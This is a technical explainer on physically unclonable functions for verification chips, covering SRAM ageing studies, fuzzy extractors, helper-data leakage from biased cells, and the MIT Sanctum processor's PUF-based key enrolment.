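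Writing the opposite value into the cell after each start-up reverses the process. The cell then holds a 0, so the right transistor ages instead. If its threshold rises from 410 to 418 millivolts, the gap widens to 18 millivolts and the cell is more likely to start as 1 than it was when new. Maes and van der Leest (2014), in *Countering the effects of silicon aging on SRAM PUFs*, tried various storage patterns in an accelerated test at 65 nanometres. Many caused less wear than natural ageing, and some made the PUF more reliable over time, with no change to the circuit.

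Anyone who reads the inverse of a secret pattern also knows the pattern, so a chip that stores the inverse has to block all other access to that memory while it is running. Storing fresh random data instead would avoid the leak and wear both sides of each memory cell about equally, but it would not strengthen the bits.

### Measurements of ageing

Wang and colleagues ran their study in real time, which is unusual. From February 2017 to February 2019, their boards switched on and off every 5.4 seconds at room temperature, about 11 million times each. Other groups accelerate the ageing. In *Reliability improvement of SRAM PUFs based on a detailed experimental study* (2024), Santana-Andreo, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues, from public research institutes in Spain and Belgium, applied 2.5 volts to cells designed for 1.2 while each cell held its preferred value. For a 2025 study, Masoumian and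 colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and Synopsys, kept two commercial boards at 75 °C for 18 weeks, which they equate to about six months of ordinary ageing.

| Study | Sample | Stress | Errors when new | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (vendor) | 16 boards | 2 years at room temperature | 2.49% | 2.97% |
| Santana-Andreo and colleagues (independent) | 832 cells, 65 nm | 10,000 seconds at about twice the normal voltage | 0.78% | 7.93%, falling to 5.33% after 14 days without power |
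| Masoumian and colleagues (university and vendor) | 2 boards, 14 nm | 18 weeks at 75 °C | 4–6% | Up to 13% |

The two-year result is reassuring. Wear was milder than an earlier accelerated test had suggested, and it slowed in the second year. Wang and colleagues explain the slowing by noting that a cell close to balance sometimes starts with the opposite value, and holding that value pushes the cell back toward its usual one. But their boards were off for nearly a third of the time and restarted constantly, whereas a verification chip in a server might hold the same values for months in much greater heat.

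Error rates vary greatly between cells, which the average doesn't show. Of the 832 cells in the Spanish–Belgian test, 788 made no errors when new, but 91 of those became unstable under stress. Several went from always starting with one value to always starting with the other. Santana-Andreo and colleagues attribute this to a further mechanism that most studies ignore. A transistor that is off but has a high voltage across it also changes, and in pull-up transistors this lowers the threshold. In the example above, the idle right-hand transistor would become easier to turn on while the left one became harder, so both changes would narrow the gap. Much of this change remained after two weeks of rest.

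The 14-nanometre figures are the most worrying. Errors grew by 1 to 1.2 percentage points a month, some 50 times as fast as in the two-year study, though the 14-nanometre chips were hotter and held their values without a break. Masoumian and colleagues compare their rate with the two-year study's 0.74% a month, but that figure is growth relative to the starting error rate and comes to only about 0.02 percentage points a month. They extrapolate their own rate to an increase of at least 36 percentage points over three years, which is probably too pessimistic because BTI slows down with time. In their own simulation of about three years, 17.5% of cells need correction, or 4.5% if the memory stores the inverse pattern. Storing the inverse also reduced errors on the real boards.

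Two boards are a small sample, and other evidence on newer processes is more favourable. *SRAM PUF Quality and Reliability Comparison* (2017) found that a 16-nanometre process gave a better PUF than a 28-nanometre one and that ageing affected a reasonably small share of bits. However, the Delft team cites the same paper as evidence of a larger ageing effect at 16 nanometres.

Vendors make stronger claims. *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF* (Neustadter, Schrijen and Simons, 2026), a Synopsys announcement, reports that the company's SRAM technology has been tested from −40 °C to 150 °C and through decades of accelerated ageing, and is in more than 1.5 billion devices. These claims are about the finished product, which includes error correction and anti-ageing measures, so they don't contradict the raw error rates above. But the announcement gives no failure rates or sample sizes,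 and the number of devices sold doesn't show how many keys failed.

Designs have long been difficult to compare. In *PUFs* (2012), Katzenbeisser, Kocabaş and colleagues complained that test conditions varied and that representative data were not public. In 2026, Li and Merchant listed published SRAM error rates from zero to 9.6% and similarly warned that test settings differed.

### Steadier bits before correction

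The simplest remedy is to read each cell several times and take the majority value. If a cell is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of five readings is wrong only 0.9% of the time. This works against random noise but not against a shift in the cell's preferred value. If heat or ageing has made the cell wrong 90% of the time, the majority will be wrong 99% of the time. He et al. consider voltage and temperature the dominant causes of instability, which limits how much voting can help. With SRAM, every extra reading needs a full power cycle. Voting leaves no stored data for an attacker to find, but each repetition lets an attacker measure the chip's power consumption again.

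Masking means finding the unstable cells at enrolment and ignoring them afterwards. Finding them normally requires many readings at several temperatures. The design by He and colleagues instead shifts the voltage inside each cell slightly in both directions, to imitate a change in conditions, and flags the cells that flip. Checking 4,096 cells takes less than 4 milliseconds. Some flagged cells become usable after a small rewiring inside the cell, and the chip masks the rest. With 31% of cells masked, the team saw no errors on its 65-nanometre chips from −20 °C to 125 °C. The team puts the error rate below 1.77 in a billion, which is the rate it would have measured if the next reading had been wrong.

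Older versions of this approach masked around 60% of cells. Selecting for long life can exclude even more cells. Santana-Andreo and colleagues measured how lopsided each cell was by lowering the supply voltage until it lost its contents. The 223 most lopsided of their 832 cells never made an error before, during or after the ageing test. Screening on ordinary microcontrollers is less thorough. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) reports a remaining error rate of 1%, which rose to 1.67% after five hours of continuous operation.

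The chip has to store its list of masked positions, and that list is often public. The positions alone don't reveal the values, but the selection can make an existing bias worse. Suppose 60% of cells start as 1 because the bell curve of mismatches is centred slightly to one side of zero. If the designer keeps only the third of cells with the largest mismatches, about 68% of those will be 1s, and the min-entropy per bit falls from 0.74 to 0.55. He and colleagues also offer a mode that repeats the check at each power-up and needs no permanent list, but a server collects the PUF values at enrolment, so the mode is unsuitable for a key that nobody else should hold.

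Deliberate burn-in uses ageing to strengthen each cell's natural tendency towards 0 or 1. Baking a chip while it stores suitable data can do this through BTI, but it takes more than 20 hours and ages everything else on the chip, and its effect partly wears off. Bhargava and Mai, in *A High Reliability PUF Using Hot Carrier Injection Based Response Reinforcement*, used a pulse of about 3 volts to drive fast electrons into the insulating layer of one chosen transistor per cell, where most of them stay. After 125 seconds of this treatment, 1,600 cells showed no errors from −20 °C to 85 °C and with the supply voltage 20% too high or too low. One chip then showed no noticeable change after simulated ageing of about 1.7 years.

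This design needs extra circuitry in every cell, including a transistor that tolerates the high voltage, and another step after manufacture. Each cell measures and reinforces its own bias, so no PUF bits leave the chip. A second array on the same test chip received its burn-in directions from outside the chip, as a backup. A dishonest factory could use that kind of access to set the bits to values it chose.

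### When a verification chip's key fails

A failed key reconstruction is a nuisance in a consumer device but a political problem in a chip that monitors a treaty, because the verifier sees only that valid reports have stopped. Even at one failure per million restarts, 10,000 chips that each restart once a day would have about four failures a year. Restarting the chip again should fix most failures caused by noise, but not those caused by ageing.

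The host state controls the building's power and cooling, so it can imitate nearly every innocent cause of chip failure. It can overheat the chip, or leave it running hot for months to speed up BTI. Zeinzinger and colleagues point out that a voltage dip can also trigger a reset that leaves old data in the SRAM, and the chip then cannot rebuild its key. A bad power supply could cause such a dip by accident, or a technician could cause it deliberately. If the rival excuses dead chips, the host can kill one whenever it has something to hide, but treating every dead chip as a violation could turn ordinary wear into a crisis.

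Spare chips would reduce the damage from a single failure, and a record of each chip's health might help explain it. The Synopsys product includes PUF monitoring, and a verification chip could include the number of corrected bits in its signed reports. A slow rise in that number would fit normal wear, while a sudden jump would call for an inspection. But a patient host could also produce a slow rise by heating the chip. The chip should report only the number of errors, not which bits were wrong. *On the systematic drift of physically unclonable functions due to aging* (2015) warns that error patterns can identify a chip as it drifts, and may weaken security if the noise depends on the data.

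An inspection after the failure may not settle the matter either. The key was the chip's proof of identity, so without it the inspectors cannot confirm that the chip is the one they installed. The host could hand over a worn-out chip of the same model and keep the original for study. To rule this out, the inspectors would need some other mark on the chip, such as a reflective-particle tag of the kind Sandia developed for missiles.

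## How an identical key is rebuilt from noisy bits

Steadier cells reduce the errors in a PUF reading but rarely eliminate them, so most chips also store public information at enrolment, called helper data, that lets them correct later readings. Helper data has to contain enough information about the first reading to correct a later one without revealing the key. These aims conflict, because correcting more errors takes more information, and an attacker can read all of it.

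### Fuzzy extractors

Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008) gave the problem its standard definition in *Fuzzy Extractors*. One intended use was fingerprints and iris scans, which, like PUF readings, are neither exactly repeatable nor perfectly random. A fuzzy extractor is a pair of procedures. The first takes a reading w and produces a key R and a public helper string P. The second takes a later reading w′ and P, and produces R again if w′ differs from w in at most t positions. If they differ in more than t positions, the second procedure may produce anything.

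The security condition is that R must look random even to someone who has P. An attacker with P who tries to tell R from a truly random string may do better than chance by at most a small number ε. Dodis and colleagues suggest that 2⁻⁸⁰ is small enough in practice. The condition must hold for every source of readings with min-entropy of at least m, however its bits are distributed, but someone still has to establish m for the source being used.

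The standard design has two parts. A "secure sketch" uses the helper data to remove errors and recover the original reading w exactly. A hash function then condenses w, which may be biased, into a shorter key that is close to uniform.

### The code-offset construction

The usual secure sketch relies on an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings called codewords. Any two codewords differ in many positions, so a decoder can recover a codeword after a few of its bits flip. An [n, k, 2t+1] code has 2ᵏ codewords of n bits each. Any two differ in at least 2t+1 positions, so the code can correct up to t errors.

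A PUF reading is almost never a codeword. The code-offset construction gets round this by publishing the difference between the reading and a randomly chosen codeword. It uses the XOR operation, which compares two strings and gives a 0 where they agree and a 1 where they differ. At enrolment the chip does the following:

1. It reads the PUF and gets w.
2. It picks a random codeword c.
3. It publishes h = w XOR c as helper data, and forgets w and c.

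At each later power-up:

1. It reads the PUF again, gets w′, and computes w′ XOR h.
2. It decodes the result to the nearest codeword, which is c if there are at most t errors.
3. It computes c XOR h, which gives back the original w, and hashes w to get the key.

The steps in the second list work because w′ is w XOR e, where e has a 1 at each error. The two copies of w cancel, so w′ XOR h equals c XOR e. The decoder therefore receives a codeword with a few flipped bits, which it can correct.

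This example uses five cells and the simplest code, the repetition code, whose only codewords are 00000 and 11111. The third cell flips between the two readings.

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| First reading, w | 10110 |
| Random codeword, c | 11111 |
| Helper data, h = w XOR c | 01001 |
| Later reading, w′ | 10010 |
| w′ XOR h | 11011 |
| Nearest codeword | 11111 |
| Recovered reading, c XOR h | 10110 |

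The hashed result is a string of random-looking bits, which some signature schemes can't use directly as a key. An RSA key, for instance, depends on large prime numbers. For these schemes, the chip can use the PUF key as the seed for a fixed key-generation routine (Delvaux, Gu and colleagues, 2015, *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation*) or use it to decrypt another key stored in ordinary memory.

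According to the same overview, a factory can compute the helper data outside the chip to save circuitry. For a verification chip that would be a serious mistake, because the machine that computes h has to receive w, and whoever runs it can then compute the key, just as with key injection. The chip can easily compute h itself, since creating helper data takes far less circuitry than decoding it.

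Step 2 of enrolment needs a random number, even when it runs on the chip. If the manufacturer can predict c, it can compute w as h XOR c from the public helper data. Dodis and colleagues describe an equivalent method for most common codes that needs no random number. The chip publishes the "syndrome" of w, a set of n−k parity checks, which is shorter than h and reveals the same information. For a repetition code, the syndrome has a 0 for each later cell that agrees with the first and a 1 for each that differs, so 10110 becomes 1001.

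### What the helper data gives away

In the five-cell example, an attacker who sees h = 01001 knows that w is either 01001 or its opposite, 10110, since there are only two codewords. Seeing h therefore reduces the min-entropy of the five fair cells from five bits to one.

Dodis and colleagues define the entropy loss as m − m̃, where m is the min-entropy of w and m̃ is the min-entropy that remains for someone who has seen the helper data. For the code-offset construction, the loss is at most n−k bits. The chip publishes n bits, but it used k random bits to choose the codeword mixed into them, so the published bits can reveal at most n−k bits of information about w.

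The hash costs something too. To guarantee that the key is within ε of uniform, its length ℓ can be at most

ℓ = m − (n − k) − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2.

With ε = 2⁻⁸⁰, the last two terms come to −158, so a 128-bit key needs 286 bits of min-entropy to remain after the helper data is published. PUF designers usually avoid this 158-bit loss by using an ordinary cryptographic hash and assuming that it behaves like a perfectly random function, in which case 128 remaining bits are enough. Delvaux, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Fuzzy Extraction of PUF-Induced Secrets*, call this an idealised heuristic. The assumption is probably a minor concern for a verification chip, whose signatures depend on unproven assumptions anyway.

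### Fifteen cells for each bit

Now suppose a chip has a 5% bit error rate and uses fifteen cells for each secret bit. It divides 1,920 cells into 128 blocks and applies the repetition code to each. A block decodes wrongly only if at least eight of its fifteen cells are wrong, which has probability

Σ C(15, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95¹⁵⁻ⁱ, for i from 8 to 15,

or about 1.8 in 10 million. The key fails if any of the 128 blocks does, so it fails about 2.3 times in 100,000, or once in 43,000 restarts.

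That is still about 23 times the usual limit of one failure in a million. Using nineteen cells per bit would meet the limit, but would take 2,432 cells in total. If heat and age pushed the error rate up to 13%, as in the worst of the ageing tests, the fifteen-cell version would fail about once in 35 restarts. A designer therefore has to choose a code that will still work when the chip is old and hot, and build in the extra cells from the start.

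The calculation also assumes that all cells are equally noisy, a common assumption that Delvaux and colleagues consider dangerous in their 2015 overview. Some cells are much noisier than others, so an acceptable average failure rate can hide individual chips that fail often. They recommend reading each cell several times at enrolment and recording the majority value. If 5% of bits differ from their usual value in every reading, two single readings will differ from each other in 9.5% of positions, but a later reading will differ from an error-free enrolment record in only 5%. Enrolment happens only once, so the extra readings add little work.

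### Codes in two layers

Repetition is a wasteful way to remove the last few errors. A concatenated code is more efficient. It uses a short repetition code to reduce the error rate to about 1%, then a more sophisticated code to correct the remaining errors.

In *PUFKY*, Maes, Van Herrewege and Verbauwhede built a complete key generator of this kind on an FPGA. Its PUF has 848 ring oscillators. The chip measures them sixteen at a time and encodes each group's order by speed in 42 bits, for a total of 2,226 bits. The team tested ten FPGAs at room temperature and at roughly 10 °C and 80 °C. They designed for an error rate of 13%, which includes a margin of two percentage points over the worst average they measured.

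The first layer takes the majority of each block of seven bits. At a 13% error rate, the majority is wrong 0.72% of the time, so just over two of the 318 blocks are wrong on average. The second layer is a BCH code, one of a standard family that can correct many scattered errors, and it can fix up to 17 among the 318 bits. Rebuilding the key then fails less than once in a billion attempts. Repetition alone would need 57 bits per key bit, or 7,296 in total, to be as reliable.

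PUFKY takes 5.62 milliseconds to produce a key and spends most of that time measuring the oscillators. Error correction and hashing take up only 18% of the circuit, which contradicted a common belief at the time that BCH decoding was too complicated for small chips.

The design has much less margin for entropy than for errors. The team estimated that the 2,226 bits contain 2,180.4 bits of entropy. The helper data could reveal as much as its full length of 2,052 bits, which leaves 128.4 bits for a 128-bit key. If the true entropy were one percentage point lower, the guaranteed remainder would fall to about 106 bits. The estimate assumes that the oscillators vary independently once the chip has subtracted each position's average speed, and ten FPGAs are too few to test that precisely. It also uses Shannon entropy, which measures average uncertainty and is generally higher than min-entropy.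 The team calculated the failure rate from the 13% figure, and its tests did not include ageing.

Better codes could save more cells. Chen, Kim and Vishwanath (2018), in *On the Key Generation Rate of Physically Unclonable Functions*, proved that if the cells are fair and independent and have an error rate of p, each cell can contribute at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits to a reliable key. At 5% this is 0.71 bits, so 180 cells would be enough in theory for a 128-bit key, against the 1,920 of the repetition code. The limit applies only to very long strings. In simulations of a more practical case, they used a polar code, a newer type that comes close to the theoretical limit as it gets longer.

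| Code | Bit error rate | Key failure rate | PUF bits for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold repetition | 5% | 2.3 in 100,000 | 1,920 |
| 57-fold repetition | 13% | Under 1 in a billion | 7,296 |
| 7-fold repetition and BCH (PUFKY) | 13% | Under 1 in a billion | 2,226 |
| Polar code, simulated (Chen and colleagues) | 20% | 1 in a million | 1,024 |

### How bias leaks through the helper data

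All of these figures assume that the cells are fair or nearly fair. If each cell instead starts as 1 with probability 60%, the 1,920 cells of the fifteen-fold design have 1,415 bits of min-entropy in total, which seems like plenty for a 128-bit key.

The helper data for a block still narrows w down to two candidates that differ in every bit. Because the cells are more likely to read 1 than 0, the attacker guesses the candidate with more 1s. This guess is correct whenever the real reading had eight or more 1s out of fifteen, which happens 78.7% of the time. Guessing a whole key takes 128 correct guesses, which has a probability of 0.787¹²⁸, or about 2⁻⁴⁴, so the 128-bit key has only about 44 bits of min-entropy.

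In general, for a repetition code over an odd number of cells n that corrects t errors, what remains of each secret bit is

H = −log₂ P(X ≤ t),

where X is the number of cells in the block with the less likely value. With n = 15, t = 7 and a 40% chance of a 0, H is 0.35 bits. Delvaux and colleagues derived this formula to replace the n−k rule, which is useless here. The block starts with 11 bits of min-entropy, and the rule allows for a loss of up to 14. Some earlier work had concluded from such figures that repetition codes leak everything, but n−k is only an upper limit on the loss.

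Min-entropy measures only how likely the attacker's first guess is to be right, so breaking a typical chip would take many more than 2⁴⁴ guesses, though far fewer than 2¹²⁸. The attacker can make these guesses on any computer, with no time limit, and check each one against the chip's public key. Some chips are also much easier to break than others. If one candidate in a block has thirteen 1s and the other has two, the attacker is almost certain which is right, and the public helper data shows which chips have many such blocks. A state that wanted to forge reports from any one of 10,000 chips would start with the chips that have the most.

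Longer repetition makes the leak worse. With 57 cells per bit, the candidate with more 1s is right about 94% of the time, and the key has only about 12 bits of min-entropy. So a designer who adds repetition to cope with an ageing chip may weaken the key.

Having equal numbers of 1s and 0s across the whole memory doesn't protect the key either. With the striped bias that Masoumian and colleagues found in newer chips, an attacker who knows the pattern can count how many cells in each candidate string have their favoured value, and the odds are the same as before. Correlation is less harmful, at least with this code. If neighbouring cells tend to agree but neither value is favoured overall, a string and its opposite are equally likely, and Delvaux and colleagues show that the secret bit remains fully secret. Correlation between different blocks could still make the key easier to guess.

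### Removing the bias first

One remedy is to use more blocks: at 0.35 bits each, 371 blocks, or 5,565 cells, restore 128 bits of min-entropy. *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs*, by Maes, van der Leest and colleagues, covers this approach in a design that combines eightfold repetition with a Golay code, another classic code. Three of the four authors worked at Intrinsic ID, the SRAM PUF vendor. Their design uses 2,880 cells to collect 180 secret bits for a 128-bit key, and by their calculation it is safe if between 41.8% and 58.2% of cells start as 1. They too count Shannon entropy, so the safe range would be narrower under min-entropy, the stricter measure. Adding more cells widens the range slowly and, in their analysis, only up to a limit.

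A code with less repetition leaks less of the secret. The [7, 4, 3] Hamming code stores four secret bits in seven cells. By the same formula, 2.66 of those bits remain secret at a 60% bias, a much better proportion than in the fifteen-fold code. But the Hamming code can correct only one error in every seven cells, which is far too few for it to be used alone.

Maes and colleagues removed the bias with a method that John von Neumann proposed in 1951. Hashing the raw reading before correcting it would also hide the bias, but a single wrong bit would then change about half of the output, and no code could repair that. In von Neumann's method, the chip takes its cells in pairs, discards every 00 and 11, and keeps the first bit of each 01 or 10. If both cells start as 1 with probability 60%, then 01 and 10 each have a probability of 0.4 × 0.6, so the bits it keeps are equally likely to be 0 or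 1. The chip publishes which pairs it kept because it has to use the same ones next time. The list reveals that the two cells in a kept pair differ, but not which of them is the 1.

This method discards most of the PUF, and Maes and colleagues found ways to discard less. Keeping both bits of each useful pair adds no secrecy, because the second is always the opposite of the first, but it helps the repetition code correct errors. They prove that the extra bit leaks nothing more when an even-length repetition code follows. The chip can also make a second pass over the discarded pairs, taking them two at a time, since 00 followed by 11 is as likely as 11 followed by 00. The table shows how many cells are needed when only 30% of them start as 1, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that a chip falls short of 1,000 usable bits.

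| Method | Cells for 1,000 usable bits | Safe to enrol repeatedly? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first bit of each useful pair | 5,334 | No |
| Keep both bits | 2,794 | No |
| Keep both bits, with further passes | About 1,500 | No |
| Mark useless pairs as blank instead of removing them | Depends on the code | Yes |

For the running example, with 60% of cells starting as 1, keeping both bits and using sixteenfold repetition would take about 4,300 cells on average. That is fewer than the 5,565 needed without debiasing, but more than twice as many as with fair cells. Maes and colleagues recommend debiasing when the share of 1s is below 40% or above 60%, and using extra cells when it is in between. Delvaux and colleagues broadly agree, and add that a strong bias usually comes from a circuit asymmetry that the designer could have avoided.

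The proof that nothing leaks assumes that all cells are independent and have the same bias. If a pair straddles two of the stripes described above, with one cell leaning 60% towards 1 and the other 60% towards 0, then 10 is more than twice as likely as 01, and an attacker can guess the kept bit correctly 69% of the time. Both cells of a pair should therefore come from the same stripe. A designer can arrange that only if someone has measured the stripes, and the factory is best placed to know about them.

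### Enrolling more than once

A chip owner may want to enrol a chip again, for example to reset its error count after years of wear. Dodis and colleagues explicitly excluded this case from their security definition. Re-enrolling is risky because each enrolment publishes new helper data about nearly the same cell values. An attacker can XOR two sets of helper data, decode the result to strip out the codewords, and learn which cells changed between the two readings.

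Repeated helper data can help an attacker guess the cell values of a biased PUF. For some years designers believed it was harmless, because an earlier proof by the cryptographer Xavier Boyen had shown that it reveals nothing new. One lightweight scheme, the reverse fuzzy extractor, had the chip send fresh helper data every time it identified itself. Delvaux and colleagues showed in 2016 that the proof doesn't apply, because it covers changes that the attacker chose and so already knows, while the changes in a PUF come from noise and contain information. After many readings, the attacker knows how stable each cell is. In a biased PUF, a very stable cell is more likely than an unstable one to have the favoured value, so the attacker's guesses improve.

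With most of the debiasing methods, noise can also push bits out of alignment. If it turns a 01 into a 11, the chip drops a pair that it kept last time, and every later bit shifts to a different part of the codeword. Marking useless pairs as blank keeps every bit in place, which is why that version can safely enrol more than once, but the code then has to correct for the blanks. With a 15% error rate and only a quarter of cells starting as 1, a 128-bit key takes 7,392 cells this way, compared with 4,890 for a version that can enrol only once.

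In a hostile data centre, the host could map the unstable cells by triggering enrolments while it heats or cools the chip. In their 2015 overview, Delvaux and colleagues suggest an enrolment interface that works once and is then permanently disabled. This seems the right choice for a verification chip, although nobody can then refresh the helper data as the chip ages, so the error-correcting code has to be strong enough for the chip's whole life.

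### Protecting the helper data

Designers usually keep helper data in ordinary memory, often on a separate chip, and assume that an attacker can read and change it. The original definition of a fuzzy extractor covers only attackers who read the data. An attacker who changes a few bits of the helper data and checks whether the key still works can learn about the secret, and researchers have broken several designs this way.

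The common defence is to hash the helper data together with w when making the key. Any change to h then changes the key, even if the decoder corrects for it, so the attacker sees a failure every time and learns much less. The chip could also keep the helper data, or a short hash of it, in fuses that nobody can rewrite. Delvaux and colleagues object that protected memory on the chip undermines the reason for using a PUF. That objection is weaker here because photographing these fuses would reveal only what was already public.

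These defences don't stop the host from erasing the helper data, which the chip needs to rebuild its key. The data is public, though, so the rival can keep a copy and have it restored. Erased helper data is one of the few causes of chip failure that the two sides could both check and repair.

### Keys without stored helper data

Permanently altering the cells is one way to avoid storing helper data. Another is to read the cells many times at every power-up and take each bit's majority value. Cortés, Faour and colleagues tried this in *FIUSE*, a 2026 design from the French research institute Inria for tiny chips, such as medical implants, that have no permanent memory. A separate circuit reads the SRAM and keeps the result away from the processor, so software never has access to the PUF or the secret.

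They estimated its reliability from 1,000 readings of each of 450,000 SRAM cells made on a 65-nanometre process. With 81 readings per power-up, a 128-bit secret came out wrong 45% of the time. The errors come from cells that are almost exactly balanced, where even many readings can give a narrow majority for either value. They also compared their method with an earlier one that creates new temporary helper data at each power-up. The earlier method did worse because the chip has to produce the same helper data every time, and with no stored record of the first reading, using several cells per bit only adds chances for error.

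The factory can lower the failure rate by discarding chips with many unstable cells. Cortés and colleagues devised a score that measures a chip's instability without revealing its secret. For a 16-bit secret, keeping only the best 60% of chips cut the failure rate from 6.6% to about 1.7 in 100,000. The improvement is much smaller for longer secrets, and 16 bits are far too few for a key.

Such failure rates are hard to justify in a server chip. A few thousand bits of public memory cost almost nothing compared with the rest of the machine, and they let the chip correct errors that repeated reading cannot remove.

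## From first power-on to a certified public key

Error correction lets a chip rebuild the same secret at every power-up. The chip must then turn that secret into a key pair, and someone must certify the public key before a remote verifier can rely on it. Sanctum, a processor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), does this without revealing the private key to its manufacturer. Lebedev and colleagues designed its start-up code on the assumption that the manufacturer may try to learn the key.

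### Enrolment in the Sanctum processor

Sanctum's PUF has 256 or 512 pairs of ring oscillators, depending on the version. The chip runs both rings of a pair for about five microseconds, counts their cycles and subtracts one count from the other. The sign of the difference gives the PUF bit. A larger difference makes the bit more reliable, because noise is less likely to reverse the sign.

Enrolment happens once, after manufacture:

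1. The start-up code checks that a one-time fuse is intact, and waits for someone to blow it.
2. The TRNG supplies a random 128-bit secret, s, and the PUF supplies a string e, with one bit for each pair of rings.
3. The chip computes b = As + e and releases b as helper data. A is a fixed table of random bits with 128 columns and one row for each pair, and all additions are XORs.
4. The chip hashes s and computes a key pair from the result. It releases the public key and erases s and the private key.
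5. The manufacturer signs the public key with its own well-known key.

Each row of A selects some bits of s to XOR together, and one PUF bit masks the result. If the PUF bits are unbiased and independent, b reveals nothing about s. If they are slightly imperfect, an attacker still has to solve hundreds of equations that each contain an unknown error, a problem called learning parity with noise that cryptographers believe is hard. This is the code-offset construction with a random code, in which As is the codeword. Random codes are normally impractical to decode, but the chip has an advantage over the attacker because it can measure which of its PUF bits are reliable.

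The fuse stops a curious manufacturer from running enrolment many times and using the repeated helper data to find the unstable PUF bits. Lebedev and colleagues note that a designer could omit the fuse by making stronger assumptions about the PUF or the hardness of the equations. On their FPGA, the start-up code cannot blow the fuse, so the manufacturer does it through a test connection. A production chip would ideally blow the fuse without outside help.

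### Rebuilding the key at each start

Each time the chip starts after that, it reads the PUF again and uses A and b to recover s. In the small example below, s has two bits, 1 and 0, and the PUF has four pairs of rings.

| Pair | Row of A | Row applied to s | First PUF bit | Published bit of b | Later PUF bit | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | High |
| 2 | 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | High |
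| 3 | 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Low |
| 4 | 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | High |

The third PUF bit has flipped, but its count difference is small, so the chip ignores that pair. For each of the other pairs, the chip XORs b with the PUF bit to remove the mask. Pair 1 shows that the two bits of s XOR to 1, and pair 2 shows that the second bit is 0, so s must be 1, 0. If the chip had picked pairs 1 and 4, it would have had the same equation twice and could not have solved for s.

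The real chip needs 128 equations for the 128 bits of s. They have a single solution only if no row is a combination of the others, which mathematicians call an invertible matrix. For random rows, the probability of this is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … × (1 − 1/2¹²⁸) = 28.9%.

The chip therefore tries about 3.5 selections of rows on average. It checks its answer by computing As + e with the new PUF reading and comparing the result with b. If s is right, the two strings differ only where PUF bits have flipped. If s is wrong, they differ in about half their positions, and the chip reads the PUF again.

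From s, the chip computes the same device key pair as at enrolment. It then hashes the software it is about to run and derives a second key pair from that hash and the device's private key. It uses the device's private key to sign the hash and the second public key together. The start-up code erases the device's private key and disables the PUF readout until the next reset, so the software has only the second key pair. Altered software would get a different key pair, and leaking that pair would expose neither the device key nor the correct software's keys.

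### Costs and gaps

Lebedev and colleagues estimated that start-up would take just under 2.4 seconds on a simulated processor with four cores running at 1 gigahertz. Erasing a gigabyte of memory took 2.35 seconds of that, while recovering the key and signing the software took only milliseconds. The start-up code needs about 75 kilobytes of permanent memory, compared with 53 for a version without a PUF. A chip can instead keep most of the code in ordinary memory and use a permanent loader of about 1.5 kilobytes to check the code's hash, which adds 0.3 milliseconds.

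The team tested the PUF by reading 512 pairs 1,024 times over several hours. About 1% of pairs were unreliable, and the most reliable 90% produced no errors. The 256-pair version needs only 128 good bits, so it can discard half its pairs. But the team ran the tests at 22 °C and did not test the effects of ageing or changes in temperature and voltage. It used 512 pairs in the larger version because earlier research on a similar PUF had recommended 450 for conditions inside a car.

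The design has a serious gap for a chip in a hostile data centre. The start-up code works in the computer's main memory, which briefly holds the device's private key before it is erased. Lebedev and colleagues assume that only the processor can access this memory, but a host with physical access could try to tap its connections. They suggest encrypting the memory if this is a concern. A verification chip could instead do the whole calculation in on-chip memory. Lebedev and colleagues also assume that the permanent start-up code has no bugs, since nobody can replace it on a finished chip.

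### A stored random key or a PUF

An earlier MIT processor, AEGIS, used a PUF in 2005. In *Design and Implementation of the AEGIS Single-Chip Secure Processor*, Suh, O'Donnell and colleagues argued that keys in fuses or rewritable memory were vulnerable because an attacker could open the package without destroying them. Tamper sensors were expensive and needed a battery, and a trusted party had to program the memory in a secure place. They argued that an attacker targeting a PUF would have to probe the chip while it was running, without disturbing the delays that produce the secret.

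AEGIS used an arbiter PUF, which races two signals. Repeated readings of the same test chip differed by 0.7%, and by 4.8% when the temperature ranged from 20 to 70 °C. Two different chips gave different answers only 23% of the time, which Suh and colleagues attributed to an asymmetric layout. Users authenticated the processor with a secret PUF response that they shared with it, so a user could forge its messages. Sanctum's public key removes that problem. Lebedev and colleagues knew of no earlier published processor that derived a public key pair from a PUF.

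The argument about trusted programming is weaker now, because a chip can generate a secret with its own TRNG and write it to its own fuses. The table compares such a chip with one that derives its secret entirely from a PUF.

| | TRNG with a stored key | PUF |
|---|---|---|
| When the secret comes into existence | When someone triggers key generation | During fabrication, though nobody has read it yet |
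| What the unpowered chip contains | The key or its seed, possibly encrypted | Physical variation and public helper data |
| What a tester can learn before enrolment | Nothing about a key that doesn't exist yet | The secret, if test connections reach the PUF |
| Ease of testing | Testers can examine unlimited output | Each chip has only a few hundred or thousand bits, and they are the secret |
| Later reliability | Depends on the memory | Needs error correction as the chip heats and ages |

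A chip can draw its key after its true random number generator (TRNG) has been tested, so the tested output will be of no use to an attacker. Lebedev and colleagues collected a gigabyte of output from Sanctum's TRNG, which samples free-running ring oscillators. With one ring per output bit, a simple estimate gave 0.9995 bits of entropy per bit, but the output passed only 15 of 114 statistical tests. It passed 108 with seven rings XORed together, and all 114 with nine.

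The same test would be impossible with a PUF, because it gives almost the same bits every time. Testers have to compare many chips instead, and they should discard any chip whose bits they have read. Lebedev and colleagues compared just four boards and found that 51 of 512 bits were the same on all four, against 64 expected by chance. This is evidence against gross bias but does little to rule out subtler patterns.

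A chip can also store nothing and generate a new key from its TRNG each time it starts. Lebedev and colleagues describe a version of Sanctum that does this on rented cloud FPGAs, where the cloud company certifies each new key. This wouldn't work for a verification chip because the host would be certifying the keys. A PUF lets the chip keep one identity across restarts, so the two states need to certify it only once.

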